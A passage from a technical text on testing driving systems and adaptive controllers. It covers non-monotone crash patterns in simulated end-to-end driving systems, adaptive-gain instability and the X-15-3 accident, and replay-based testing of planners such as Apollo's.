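| LGSVL | 10.5% to 58.1% | none | unsafe from every start at traffic lights |
| InterFuser | 5.1% to 65.5% | 1.7% of merges, 3.8% of lane changes | none |
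| MILE | 9.5% to 60.3% | 7.3% of traffic-light crossings | never changes lanes |
| Transfuser | 6.8% to 71.5% | 4.2% of merges | never changes lanes or crosses at lights |
| LMDrive | 2.5%, merges only | 4.9% of merges | never changes lanes, unsafe at both kinds of crossing |

Each of the four end-to-end systems failed on easier cases in one or two situations, but only one of the four modular systems did. With so few systems, this is weak evidence that the type of design matters. If design made no difference, all four end-to-end systems would still be among the five affected 1 time in 14 by chance.

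The percentages are shares of the tests in a grid, not of encounters on the road. The test generator adds distances where a system changes from waiting to going, which raises the share of failures at the switch. Most failures at crossings with yield signs were not crashes. Transfuser has the highest figure in the table, 71.5%, but its published grids show crashes in only 30 of 1,500 runs. In the other failures, both vehicles were inside the junction at once, which the pass criteria forbid, or the ego vehicle stopped in the arriving vehicle's way.

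At these crossings, Transfuser never waited safely. It failed almost every test in which the arriving vehicle started within 25 m and passed almost every test at 30 m or more, much as a car that never waits would. This is bad driving, but it is monotone, so a tester who found the limit near 30 m could safely extend the result to longer gaps.

A system can also show no cases of passing a hard test and failing an easier one because it never passed the hard tests. Autoware never changed lanes, so its lane-change tests cannot show whether it would change lanes safely at a short gap but crash at a longer one. The "none" entries for Autoware, Carla and LGSVL are therefore weaker evidence of monotone behaviour than they look.

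### A crash between two passes

The clearest failure on an easier case occurs in Transfuser's merging tests. In one series, the ego vehicle starts at 4 m/s and the arriving vehicle is 15 m from the merge point. When the parked vehicle is 400 m or 480 m beyond the merge point, the ego vehicle merges first without a crash. At 440 m, all five runs end in a crash.

The neighbouring rows of the grid show the same pattern. The table gives the number of crashes out of the number of recorded runs:

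| Distance of arriving vehicle | Parked vehicle at 400 m | At 440 m | At 480 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 10 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 15 m | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 25 m | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 30 m | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 35 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Across the two merging grids, 60 runs ended in crashes away from the switch, and the parked vehicle was at 440 m in all 60.

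The ego vehicle needs almost two minutes to cover 440 m at 4 m/s, so these crashes happen long after the merge and don't result from misjudging the gap. Li and colleagues explain that one of the two moving vehicles fails to follow the other safely. In 39 of the 60 crashes, the ego vehicle had gone first and the arriving vehicle ran into it. In the other 21, the ego vehicle had waited, then ran into the arriving vehicle while following it. Li and colleagues give no reason why this happens only at 440 m. Since the system copes with 400, 480 and 520 m, the cause is more likely to be something about that stretch of the simulated road than the distance itself.

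A tester who assumed monotone behaviour would have counted every longer distance as covered after the pass at 40 m, and so would have had no reason to test 440 m. Because the tests were 40 m apart, even they don't show how wide the dangerous range is, or whether there are other dangerous ranges between the tested points.

InterFuser has a similar fault at short range. In a merge at 4 m/s with the arriving vehicle 4.2 m away, it waits safely in all five runs at each distance when the parked vehicle is 80 m or 280 m beyond the merge point. When the parked vehicle is 200 m beyond that point, InterFuser drives into the arriving vehicle in all five runs.

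### Why systems fail at the switch

When merging from rest, MILE can fail near the distance at which it switches from waiting to going first. With the arriving vehicle 7.5 m from the merge point, the ego vehicle waits for it to pass. At 12.5 m, the ego vehicle goes first and merges safely. At 10 m, it goes and hits the arriving vehicle. This happened in all 65 runs in which the parked vehicle was 40 m or more beyond the merge point.

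A small error in prediction is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose that the arriving vehicle travels at 6.5 m/s and the ego vehicle needs 1.8 seconds to get clear, but its controller predicts 1.3 seconds (these two times are illustrative, not measured). The controller goes whenever the arriving vehicle is more than 1.3 seconds away:

| Distance of arriving vehicle | Time until it arrives | Decision | Result |
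|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 m | 1.2 s | wait | safe |
| 10 m | 1.5 s | go | crash |
| 12.5 m | 1.9 s | go | safe |

At distances between about 8.5 and 11.7 m, the controller goes even though the ego vehicle doesn't have enough time to get clear. If the controller made the opposite error and predicted 2.3 seconds, it would never crash, but it would wait needlessly at distances between 11.7 and 15 m. Errors in estimating the other vehicle's speed or distance have the same effects.

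Each of the two actions is monotone by itself. A car that always waits at the merge point is never hit there, and one that always goes crashes at distances below 11.7 m and is safe above that. The non-monotone pattern appears only because the controller switches between the two actions at the wrong distance, just as Graham's scheduler finished later because shorter tasks changed the order in which it ran them.

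The margin for error is also smallest near the switch. If the arriving vehicle is 40 m away, the controller can be wrong by several seconds and still merge safely. Near the shortest feasible gap, it has to predict its own acceleration and the other vehicle's arrival to within a fraction of a second. Li and colleagues suggest that systems do badly here because the situation is rare and requires very precise calculation. In their 2024 study of the modular systems, they had traced most accidents to the same point, where the systems overestimated what the vehicle could do as it changed from approaching carefully to trying to cross.

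Random tests are unlikely to find such failures. MILE's dangerous range lies between 7.5 and 12.5 m, so at most 2.5% of starting distances chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 200 m would fall inside it. A tester who knows about the switch can look for it by finding two neighbouring distances at which the system makes different decisions, then testing at closely spaced distances between them.

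This is the main reason for classifying these failures separately. Li and colleagues regard them as borderline cases, whereas failures on easier cases "can occur in completely unexpected situations". The distinction also reflects what a pass can prove. MILE passes at 7.5 m by waiting, which gives no reason to expect a safe merge at 10 m. It first merges safely at 12.5 m, and its merges from rest are safe at every longer distance tested.

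The distinction is reasonable, but testers can draw it only if they record how the system passed. A tester who records only whether there was a crash would see a pass at 7.5 m, a failure at 10 m and a pass at 12.5 m. By that standard, more than five of the eight systems would probably count as non-monotone, because all eight fail at the switch in at least one situation.

### How much the results can bear

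Five runs per test are enough to detect a frequent failure but not to rule out an occasional one. A system that crashes in 45% of runs has about a 5% chance of passing all five, because (1 − 0.45)⁵ ≈ 0.05, so five passes show with 95% confidence only that the crash rate is below about 45%.

The Transfuser result holds despite this objection. At 15 m, Transfuser crashed in all five runs with the parked vehicle at 440 m and in none of the nine runs with it at 400 or 480 m. If the crash risk were the same at all three distances, five crashes in these 14 runs would all fall at 440 m by chance only once in 2,002 cases. The 440 m distance also stands out in several other rows.

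Some of InterFuser's anomalies are much weaker. At five combinations of distances, for example with the arriving vehicle 15 m away and the parked one at 240 m, only one run out of five ended in a crash. These were the only crashes in roughly 900 merging runs with gaps longer than the one at the switch, or about one in 180. A constant risk of that size would produce the same scatter of single crashes over the grid. It would be far too high for a real car, but it would not mean that the system handles those combinations worse than harder ones.

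In all five of these crashes, the arriving vehicle hit the ego vehicle from behind after the ego vehicle had merged and stopped for the parked one. Whether the ego vehicle is to blame is debatable, but excluding such crashes does not eliminate the problem. The 1.7% in the table corresponds to 28 of 1,650 runs, and in 23 of those the ego vehicle hit the arriving vehicle. For Transfuser, the 21 crashes in which the ego vehicle hit the vehicle it was following would also remain.

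MILE has the highest rate of failures on easier cases, 7.3%, but its result is the least alarming of the end-to-end results because none of the failures, 11 of 150 runs at traffic lights, was a crash. The ego vehicle started from rest and was sometimes still in the junction when the light for the side road turned green. It cleared the junction in time in all five runs with the parked vehicle at 200 m, but in only three with the parked vehicle at 440 m. MILE gives the same output for the same input, so the difference comes from small variations in the simulated images. These can change the outcome because the car barely clears the junction in five seconds.

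The ranking doesn't account for the length of a test. A parked vehicle at 520 m leaves more safe courses than one at 40 m, so the merge ranks as easier, but the ego vehicle also has to drive much farther before the test ends. If a system has a 0.1% chance of a serious error in every second of driving, it fails about 1% of ten-second tests and almost 10% of 100-second tests, even if distance has no effect on its skill. LMDrive often ran off the road after merging, and in the tests at 4 m/s this happened mainly when the parked vehicle was far away, so test length may explain part of its record. Test length can't explain Transfuser's crashes, because the tests at 480 and 520 m were even longer and ended safely.

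Two of the overall failures have simpler explanations than poor decision-making. Transfuser's top speed is 4 m/s, so it needs the full five seconds to drive through a 20 m junction, and not crossing on yellow is sensible. Li and colleagues found that Transfuser could not change lanes within 45 m of a stationary vehicle, but the lane-change tests placed one 1.9 m ahead. MILE and LMDrive could not change lanes even on an empty road.

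The results also cover a narrow range of driving. Transfuser is the slowest of the four end-to-end systems, and even the fastest, MILE and LMDrive, reach only 6.5 m/s (23 km/h). Li and colleagues warn that these low speeds may hide faults that would appear at higher speeds. All eight are open systems, tested in a simulator in versions from 2025 or earlier, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how often a current commercial car would fail. The counterexample still shows that monotone behaviour cannot be taken for granted in other driving systems.

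### Different results in equally hard cases

Testers can also look for inconsistent behaviour by comparing two equally hard cases, because a system that passes one should pass the other.

Moving a test to a different place on the map is one way to create such a pair. Li and colleagues report that driving systems can pass a test and then fail it when the testers rotate the arrangement of vehicles, keeping all distances and speeds the same. To a human driver, this would be like meeting the same traffic on a road that runs north instead of east. This result makes it more plausible that Transfuser's crashes at 440 m depend on the place rather than the distance.

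Another way is to add a vehicle that should make no difference. In one merging test, an LMDrive car started at the entrance to the main road and merged ahead of a vehicle arriving from 35 m away. The testers then added a second vehicle behind the first, 45 m from the merge point. Merging ahead of the first vehicle would also have put the car ahead of the second, but the car waited for both to pass.

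LMDrive's behaviour varies between runs, so a single example like this could be due to chance. The earlier grid makes that less likely, because when LMDrive started from rest with one arriving vehicle at 35 m, it waited only if the parked vehicle stood right at the merge point. In the other 65 runs, it either merged safely or ran off the road. Waiting is safe, so the change did not make the system fail a safety test, but it shows that a pass with one arriving vehicle is not evidence about what the system will do with two.

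### What the Carla Leaderboard finds instead

The four end-to-end systems had all been evaluated before on the Carla Leaderboard, where the ego vehicle drives a route of several hundred metres or more through a simulated town with 100 to 200 other vehicles placed at random. Pedestrians, cyclists and other hazards appear along the way. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for every incident, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

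Li and colleagues ran all four systems on four sets of Leaderboard routes. These are the results for the set called Town05, which has ten routes averaging 1.5 km:

| System | Average score | Share of route completed | Vehicles hit per km | Red lights run per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 57.6 | 85% | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Transfuser | 49.1 | 94% | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| LMDrive | 27.1 | 29% | 0.77 | 0.00 |
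| MILE | 10.0 | 100% | 1.87 | 1.71 |

InterFuser and MILE did better overall than the other two systems in the critical tests. InterFuser also came first on all four sets of Leaderboard routes, but Transfuser came second on all four and MILE came last on two. One reason for the difference is that the two testing methods cover different abilities. MILE hit 1.54 pedestrians per kilometre in Town05, but the critical tests contain no pedestrians.

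The Leaderboard also has weaknesses. Neither Town05 nor Longest6, which is the largest of the other sets by distance, includes overtaking scenarios, so a system that can't change lanes around a parked car loses little there. The Leaderboard also counts crashes that were not the ego vehicle's fault, and some of its scenarios are unrealistic, including one in which another vehicle travels at up to 55 m/s (198 km/h). Because the other traffic starts from rest at random positions, a route may never produce the narrow range of gaps in which MILE crashes.

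The critical tests missed a more basic fault, which is that some systems can drive through red lights. InterFuser passed 140 of 150 runs at traffic lights and seemed to be one of the best systems, but when the testers had it face a red light, it drove through, as did MILE and LMDrive. In the critical tests the light had just turned yellow, and a car that goes at once can clear the junction in time, so a car that drives on regardless of the light will often pass the test. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary driving scenarios would have exposed the fault, and the Leaderboard figures for MILE confirm this. InterFuser ran only 0.19 red lights per kilometre in Town05, which suggests that it does stop at some of them.

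The criticality order does not rank stopping at a red light on an empty road as easier than deciding whether to go on yellow, though most drivers would. Going is a safe option in the yellow-light test but not at the red light, so passing the yellow-light test would be no evidence that a system stops at red, even if the system were perfectly monotone.

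## Controllers whose response depends on their history

Two tests that look identical to the tester can give different results if the controller retains information from before the test began. A pass therefore covers a situation only together with the history that led to it. Adaptive controllers are the clearest case, because they store what they learn in parameters that keep changing while they run.

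### How an adaptive controller adjusts itself

The same movement of an aircraft's ailerons rolls it faster at high speed than at low speed, so fixed controller settings that suit one speed may not suit another. Lavretsky (2024), in *Adaptive Control*, gives a rule for adjusting a roll controller in flight. The controller calculates the roll rate that the pilot's command would produce in an ideal aircraft and subtracts it from the measured roll rate to get an error. It then changes each of its parameters in proportion to this error multiplied by the signal that the parameter scales.

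A simpler example shows why such rules work. Suppose a controller has to keep a quantity x at zero, for instance a car's distance from the centre of its lane. Without control, x changes at the rate ax, where a is unknown. The controller applies a correction −kx, so x' = (a − k)x, and x shrinks if the gain k is larger than a. Since a is unknown, the controller raises k whenever x is not zero, by the rule k' = γx², where γ sets the speed of adaptation.

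To prove that this works for every a, choose any fixed number k* larger than a and define

V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ).

Differentiating V and substituting the two rules gives V' = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = −(k* − a)x², which is never positive. So V never grows, x and k stay bounded, and one can show that x approaches zero. The proof covers every value of a and every starting state, which no set of tests could do, but it assumes that the controller measures x exactly and acts without delay.

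### A test that ends too soon

Without those two assumptions, the same rule can destabilize the system it controls. Suppose a = 0 and each correction takes effect after a delay τ, so x'(t) = −k·x(t − τ). This system is stable only if kτ is less than π/2. At that limit, x oscillates with a period of 4τ, so each correction responds to a measurement a quarter of a cycle old, which is just late enough to keep the oscillation going. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, k must stay below 15.7.

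Now let k start at 2 and grow at 10 times the squared measurement, so that it can never decrease. Even when x is practically zero, sensor noise makes the measurement fluctuate. If the noise has a root-mean-square value of 0.1, k grows by 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 per second. After 60 seconds it is 8, well within the limit, and after about 137 seconds it reaches 15.7. The oscillations then grow, which makes k rise faster.

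The controller passes a 60-second test but fails a longer one under the same mild noise. Repeating the short test doesn't reveal the failure if the tester restarts the controller each time. A thousand such tests take almost 17 hours, but k never exceeds 8.

More noise would expose the fault sooner. At a noise level of 0.2, k grows four times as fast and reaches the limit after 34 seconds. Making the test harder in a more obvious way, such as starting the car farther from the centre of the lane, would also increase k, but the tester could then mistake the fault for a problem with large errors. In service, the fault can develop over time without any large error.

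### Drift and bursting

Many adaptive controllers estimate several parameters at once, which works only if their signals vary enough. Suppose a car's deceleration is cp + d, where p is the brake pressure in suitable units, c is the strength of the brakes and d is the effect of drag and slope. The true values are c = 2 and d = 1. If the car always brakes with p = 2, it decelerates at 5 m/s², but c = 1 and d = 3 would give the same result. Noise can therefore move the estimates from the right pair to the wrong one without causing any visible error, which is called parameter drift. If the car then makes an emergency stop with p = 4, the controller predicts a deceleration of 7 m/s², but the actual deceleration is 9 m/s².

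Engineers prevent this by requiring persistent excitation, which means that the signals vary in enough independent ways, again and again, to determine all the parameters. If φ is the list of signals that the parameters multiply, here (p, 1), there must be a window length T and a positive number α such that

∫ φφᵀ ds ≥ αI

over every window of length T, where I is the identity matrix. A constant pressure fails this condition, and a pressure that keeps alternating between 2 and 4 meets it. Ordinary operation may not supply such variation, and a controller that adds its own test signals shakes the vehicle.

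If the adaptation rule can lower parameters as well as raise them, drift can lead to bursting. During a calm period, the parameters drift until the system becomes unstable and starts to oscillate. The oscillation provides enough information for the rule to return the parameters to good values. The system then settles, and the drift begins again. A test run during a calm period passes, and an engineer who sees only the bursts may mistake them for random faults.

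### The counterexamples of the 1980s

By the early 1980s, researchers had stability proofs for many adaptive controllers. The proofs assumed that the design model included everything that mattered about the system's motion. Real systems also have unmodelled dynamics, such as the bending of a wing or the lag of a motor, which designers leave out because they hardly affect slow movements.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that these omissions could make existing adaptive controllers unstable. They found two places in the adaptive loop where a bounded input can have an unbounded effect. As a result, a sine wave at certain frequencies in the command signal, or a small persistent disturbance in the measured output, can keep raising the controller gain until it excites the unmodelled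 dynamics.

In their best-known example, the designer models the system as 2/(s + 1), in the notation engineers use for a system's response at different frequencies. The real system has a further factor, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which is almost 1 for slow signals. Under simple feedback with gain k, the designer's model is stable for every positive k. With the extra factor, stability depends on the polynomial

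s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k,

and the standard test requires 31 × 259 to be greater than 229 + 458k, so k must stay below about 17. The adaptive rule has no information about that limit.

The problem affected more than one design. *Adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, Rohrs's 1982 thesis, analysed three common families of adaptive controller in both continuous and discrete time. The paper by Rohrs and colleagues had already caused years of discussion when a journal published it in 1985, followed by a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström. The counterexamples were consistent with the earlier proofs but showed that real systems might not meet the proofs' assumptions.

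### Dead zones, projection and leakage

Engineers responded by limiting what the adaptive rule can do. A dead zone stops adaptation while the measured error is small enough to be noise. Projection holds each parameter within a fixed range. Leakage pulls it steadily back towards a chosen value. The table applies each remedy to the controller with the 0.1-second delay, where y is the measurement and the noise level is 0.1:

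| Remedy | Rule for the gain k | What happens to k | What the engineer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | k' = 10y² | passes 15.7 after about 137 s | – |
| Dead zone | no change while y is between −0.3 and 0.3 | stays at 2 if the noise stays in this range | the largest noise |
| Projection | k' = 10y², but k may not exceed 12 | reaches 12 after 100 s and stays there | the safe range of k |
| Leakage | k' = 10y² − 0.02(k − 2) | approaches 7 | the usual noise level |

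Each remedy fails if the engineer's information is wrong. If the delay is 0.15 seconds instead of 0.1, the limit falls to 10.5 and projection allows an unstable gain. If the noise level doubles, k moves toward 22 even with leakage. The dead zone also has a permanent drawback, because the controller no longer learns from real errors smaller than 0.3.

Projection and leakage also make testing easier. Projection sets a known upper limit on the gain, so testers can test the controller at that limit. Leakage makes the influence of the past fade. In the example, k gets 98% of the way to its final value in about 200 seconds, so a test of a few minutes is good evidence about hours of operation at the same noise level.

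Later researchers used the original counterexample as a benchmark. Nguyen, of NASA's Ames Research Center, applied a modified adaptive rule to it and found that the modification has a limiting value that depends on the kind of uncertainty. Valavani, who had co-written the counterexample, and Gregory report flight tests in which a small unmanned aircraft with a newer design, L1 adaptive control, stayed stable although the testers had added unmodelled dynamics. These results show that newer rules can work under conditions like those in which the old ones failed, but they are weaker evidence about disturbances that nobody thought to add.

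### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller raised its gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, at the verge of instability, and then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. The designers therefore didn't need accurate data on the aircraft's aerodynamics.

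The system flew 65 times on the X-15, in conditions ranging from dense air at high speed to altitudes where the air exerts almost no force on the control surfaces. NASA found that it gave the pilot nearly the same response in almost all aerodynamic conditions. But pilot commands and stray signals sometimes lowered the gain at the wrong moment, and at other times the gain exceeded the stable limit and the aircraft's motions grew. Earlier tests on an F-101 had missed some problems that appeared as soon as engineers connected the controller to an X-15 simulator, because the X-15's control linkage had much more play.

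In thin air the control surfaces have little effect, so the MH-96 raised its gain to the maximum. When the aircraft descended, the surfaces became effective again and the gain had to come down in time. The stored gain reflected the conditions the aircraft had just left, so two descents at the same speed and altitude could begin with different gains.

On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 broke up during its 65th flight, killing the pilot, Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the sequence:

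| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:31:07 | Arcing in the motor of an experiment disturbs the electrical system |
| 10:31:40 | Adams begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, exceeds the specified bank angles, and the aircraft starts drifting to the right |
| 10:33:05 | He takes direct control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air |
| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
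| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 begins to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The MH-96 adaptive controller's clearest contribution to the accident came in the last 17 seconds. Barshi and colleagues conclude that its oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and that the controller was known to oscillate in this way at or near maximum gain. They also criticize the design for letting a fault in the controller interfere with the pilot's commands.

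Barshi and colleagues attribute the start of the accident to other causes. Nobody had tested the experiment's motor for high-altitude flight. The pilot's main attitude display had two modes that he could confuse, and he had no reliable backup when the computer behind it malfunctioned. Ground control saw signs of trouble but kept telling him he was doing well. They think the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted it, and that the final oscillation would probably not have occurred if Adams had switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise attributes the loss to a combination of electrical, flight-control and instrument failures that misled the pilot.

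Control theorists have asked whether a better adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky examine how the MH-96 and the aircraft's dynamics might together have caused the instability, and design a replacement controller with a stability proof. In an earlier conference version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), they simulated the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. Under the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted about 15° off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spinning dive, while the adaptive gain oscillated. The aircraft recovered and completed the manoeuvre when simulated with the new controller.

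The simulation shows that one assumed fault is enough to produce a similar accident, but not that this fault occurred. It didn't reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin, and it didn't include the pilot's displays. The replacement controller was also designed for the kind of fault simulated, a loss of control effectiveness. Dydek and colleagues claim that with a modern controller all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely, which is a much broader claim than a simulation of one fault can support.

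The X-15-3 had completed 64 flights before the accident. Even if those flights had been independent trials under the same conditions, they would show with 95% confidence only that the risk of a loss was below about 4.6% per flight. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system, so there is no larger record from which to estimate the risk.

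### Restarting a manoeuvre halfway

A driving system's response can depend on its history even if its parameters never change. A tester who watches a car brake from 20 m/s to a stop may conclude that it can also stop from 15 m/s at the point where it passed through that speed. Li and colleagues argue that coverage-based testing relies on this kind of inference, because it counts every state a test passes through as tested. The inference is justified if restarting a manoeuvre from any state it passed through reproduces the rest of the manoeuvre, a property they call determinacy.

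For braking, let VB(v, x) be the speed of a car that started braking at speed v and has since travelled a distance x. The braking is determinate if

VB(v, x + d) = VB(VB(v, x), d)

for all distances x and d. In words, braking over the whole distance gives the same final speed as braking over the first part, restarting and braking over the second.

Constant deceleration b satisfies this condition. It gives VB(v, x) = √(v² − 2bx), and restarting from this speed and braking over a further distance d gives √((v² − 2bx) − 2bd), which equals √(v² − 2b(x + d)). With b = 5 m/s², a car that starts at 20 m/s slows to 15 m/s after 17.5 m and stops after another 22.5 m. A car that starts braking at 15 m/s also needs 22.5 m to stop.

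A delay is enough to break the rule. Suppose the brakes take effect half a second after the controller first detects an obstacle. From 20 m/s, the car travels 10 m before it slows and needs 50 m in all to stop. If the obstacle is 50 m ahead when detected, the car has 22.5 m left when its speed has fallen to 15 m/s, which is just enough. If a test starts at 15 m/s with the obstacle 22.5 m ahead, the car travels 7.5 m before the brakes take effect and hits the obstacle at 8.7 m/s. Position and speed are the same at 15 m/s in both cases, but in the first the brakes are already on.

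This controller still behaves monotonically, so a tester can extend the result to slower starts at the same distance, but not to later points in the same manoeuvre, where the obstacle is also closer.

Determinacy also differs from determinism, which means that the same situation always has the same outcome. The controller with the delay is deterministic, because it makes the same 50 m stop every time, but it is not determinate. Conversely, a driving system that chose at random between braking at 2 m/s² and at 5 m/s² would not be deterministic. Each way of braking would still be determinate, because a restart that kept the same braking rate would reproduce the rest of the stop.

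### What the restarts showed

Li and colleagues checked the eight driving systems from the earlier tests. All except LGSVL failed the condition for braking, and all eight failed the corresponding condition for acceleration. Apollo needed 26.0 m more to stop from 27.5 m/s when it started at that speed than when it had slowed down from 30 m/s. For Autoware, the difference was 22.1 m.

These differences are large enough to matter. If a car decelerates at 5 m/s² and its stopping distance is 26 m too long, it hits the obstacle at about 16 m/s (58 km/h). A car could realistically be cruising at 27.5 m/s when an obstacle comes into view.

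The cause could nevertheless be as simple as a delay before the brakes take full effect. At 27.5 m/s, a car covers 26.0 m in 0.95 seconds and 22.1 m in 0.80 seconds, so a delay of that length would explain the figures. A tester who knew about the delay could allow for it.

In a test of acceleration, the Carla driving system approached a junction with yield signs at 5 m/s, 11.05 m from the conflict point. The arriving vehicle was 27.6 m from that point, and a stationary vehicle stood 12.6 m beyond it. The car accelerated, crossed first and stopped safely. On the way, it was at one moment travelling at 6.3 m/s, 8.35 m before the conflict point, with the arriving vehicle 20.75 m away. When Li and colleagues started a new test from the same speed and positions, the car accelerated less and collided with the arriving vehicle.

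If a run restarted with only positions and speeds set differs from the original run, the tester can't tell from that alone where the difference comes from. The driving system may have stored a plan or an earlier throttle command. But the simulated engine also has a state, such as its gear and speed, and a moving car with its throttle closed won't accelerate like one whose throttle is already open. In either case the tester can't count the intermediate state as tested, but the repair depends on the cause.

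Li and colleagues recommend building each manoeuvre from a transition function π. At every time step, π takes the car's current state q and the current state s of its surroundings, and returns the car's next state, π(q, s). The rest of the manoeuvre depends only on q and on what the surroundings do next, so restarting from q reproduces it if the surroundings behave the same way. Any deterministic program has this form if q includes everything the program has stored, so the recommendation is useful only if q is limited to quantities that testers can measure and set.

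### Memory, chance and the simulator

A test can also give a different result when nobody has changed anything on purpose. For this reason, Li and colleagues ran each of their tests of end-to-end systems five times. To find the source of a difference, testers can hold one part of the system fixed and repeat the rest:

| What the tester repeats | What varies | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| The same current inputs after different histories | the controller's output | memory in the controller |
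| The same inputs from the same stored memory | the controller's output | randomness in the controller |
| The same commands from the same simulated starting state | the vehicle's path or the sensor data | randomness in the simulator |

The controller's memory and randomness are still present when the car is on the road, so the failures they cause are real. Randomness in the simulator may produce failures that no real car would have, or hide failures that a real car would have. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways earlier researchers dealt with unreliable simulators. Some measured the effect on test results, others ran the same scenario in several simulators and kept the failures that did not depend on a single simulator, and others discarded every result they could not reproduce. Discarding these results is risky because a rare failure of the driving system is also hard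 to reproduce.

Timing can make repeated runs differ even if every program is deterministic. The modules of Apollo and Autoware run at the same time and exchange messages. The planner computes a trajectory from the latest messages it has received. If a message arrives a few milliseconds later in one run than in another, the planner may use an older one and choose a different path. Modules in a real car also run at the same time, so this variation is not purely an artefact of simulation.

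Huai and colleagues measured the effect in Apollo. They used eight test generators to produce 6,158 scenarios, 658 of which ended in a collision, and then ran each scenario nine more times. Between 564 and 598 of the 658 collisions recurred in any one rerun, and 471 recurred in all nine. If every collision had the same chance of recurring, about 88%, only about a third would have recurred in all nine. The variation must therefore be concentrated in a minority of scenarios. Of the 187 collisions that did not recur every time, roughly half to two thirds recurred in each rerun.

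In one of the unstable scenarios, the car sometimes pulled up beside a vehicle waiting at a red light, turned left from a lane meant for going straight, and hit the vehicle. In 16 of 20 simulations, it waited behind the vehicle instead. At that rate, the probability that five runs would all pass is 0.8⁵, or about one third.

### Replaying what the planner received

DeFT turns such an unstable scenario into a repeatable test of the planner alone. It records the messages that the modules exchange during a simulation, then infers which messages the planner probably used to produce each trajectory. These messages can't be newer than the trajectory, recent messages are more likely than old ones, and the planner never goes back to a message older than the one it used in the previous step. DeFT feeds these sets of messages to the planner again in their original order, so that the planner rebuilds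 its memory.

The replay reproduced 97% of 231,463 planned trajectories exactly, while rerunning the whole scenario reproduced only about 0.5% on average. Exact agreement is a strict standard for a rerun, because even a millimetre's difference counts as a failure. When the differences summed over all points of a trajectory could total up to about 7 m, the replay matched 99% and the reruns 72%. The replay also reproduced the faulty trajectory behind each of the 658 collisions every time. In a smaller experiment with Autoware, most replayed trajectories also matched the originals exactly.

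These results support the claim that Apollo's planner is deterministic and that much of the variation comes from its inputs. They also show that a failure seen once can be worth keeping, because reproducing it by replay took Huai and colleagues 44% to 78% less time than rerunning the scenario until it happened again.

Replay is much less informative after engineers change the planner. The recorded messages come from a drive under the old planner, and they stay the same whatever the new one does. DeFT counts the fault as gone when the planner no longer produces the faulty trajectory, but the new trajectory could lead to a different collision. The engineers would have to rerun the full simulation to find out.

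Recording can also slow the planner. When Huai and colleagues added code to save the planner's inputs directly, each step took about 50 milliseconds longer, an increase of almost 23%, which could change the timing they wanted to study. DeFT avoids this by listening to the messages and reconstructing the inputs afterwards, which takes about 52 milliseconds of computing time per step.

### Adding memory to the tested state

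If hidden memory is the only reason a restart gives a different result, testers can make the inference valid again by including the memory in the test case. For the car with the half-second delay, the state would be its position, speed and the time since the controller first saw the obstacle. A restart that sets all three reproduces the rest of the stop exactly. This works only if the list is complete and testers can set every item on it.

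Even from the same complete state, a random controller may pass a test once and fail it the next time, so the tester has to estimate a failure rate from repeated runs. Saving the starting value of the random number generator makes a run repeatable, but the test then covers only one of the possible outcomes.

Each quantity the controller stores also adds a dimension to the test grid. One adaptive parameter with ten values expands the earlier grid of 10,000 traffic situations to 100,000 tests, which take eleven and a half days at ten seconds each. Three such parameters expand it to 10 million tests, which take more than three years. No such grid could cover a trained network that carries thousands of numbers from one moment to the next.

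Testers can avoid the grid if they know how the memory affects the result. With the delayed brakes, the worst case is always a controller that has only just seen the obstacle, so one test at each speed and distance covers every later moment. An adaptive gain needs at least two tests, at its lowest and highest values, because a low gain may correct errors too slowly and a high one may cause oscillation. Chip designers check both the slow and fast corners for a similar reason. Intermediate gains need tests too unless engineers can show that the worst result always occurs at the lowest or highest gain.

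Fading memory also reduces how much history the tester has to reproduce. If a planner uses only the last 20 sets of messages, the tester needs to reproduce only those 20. For a controller without such a limit, the tester can replay a whole recorded drive, as DeFT does, but this covers only histories that someone has recorded.

Engineers can test other histories by setting the controller's memory directly, but this can also pair a memory with conditions that never occur together, such as a gain suited to thin air in an aircraft that has been near the ground for ten minutes. A failure in such a test may be a false rejection. To rule out these pairings, engineers need to know which memories can arise in service. They can limit the memory with projection, or with a supervisor that stops adaptation when a parameter leaves the tested range.

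## Coverage measures for neural networks and driving scenarios

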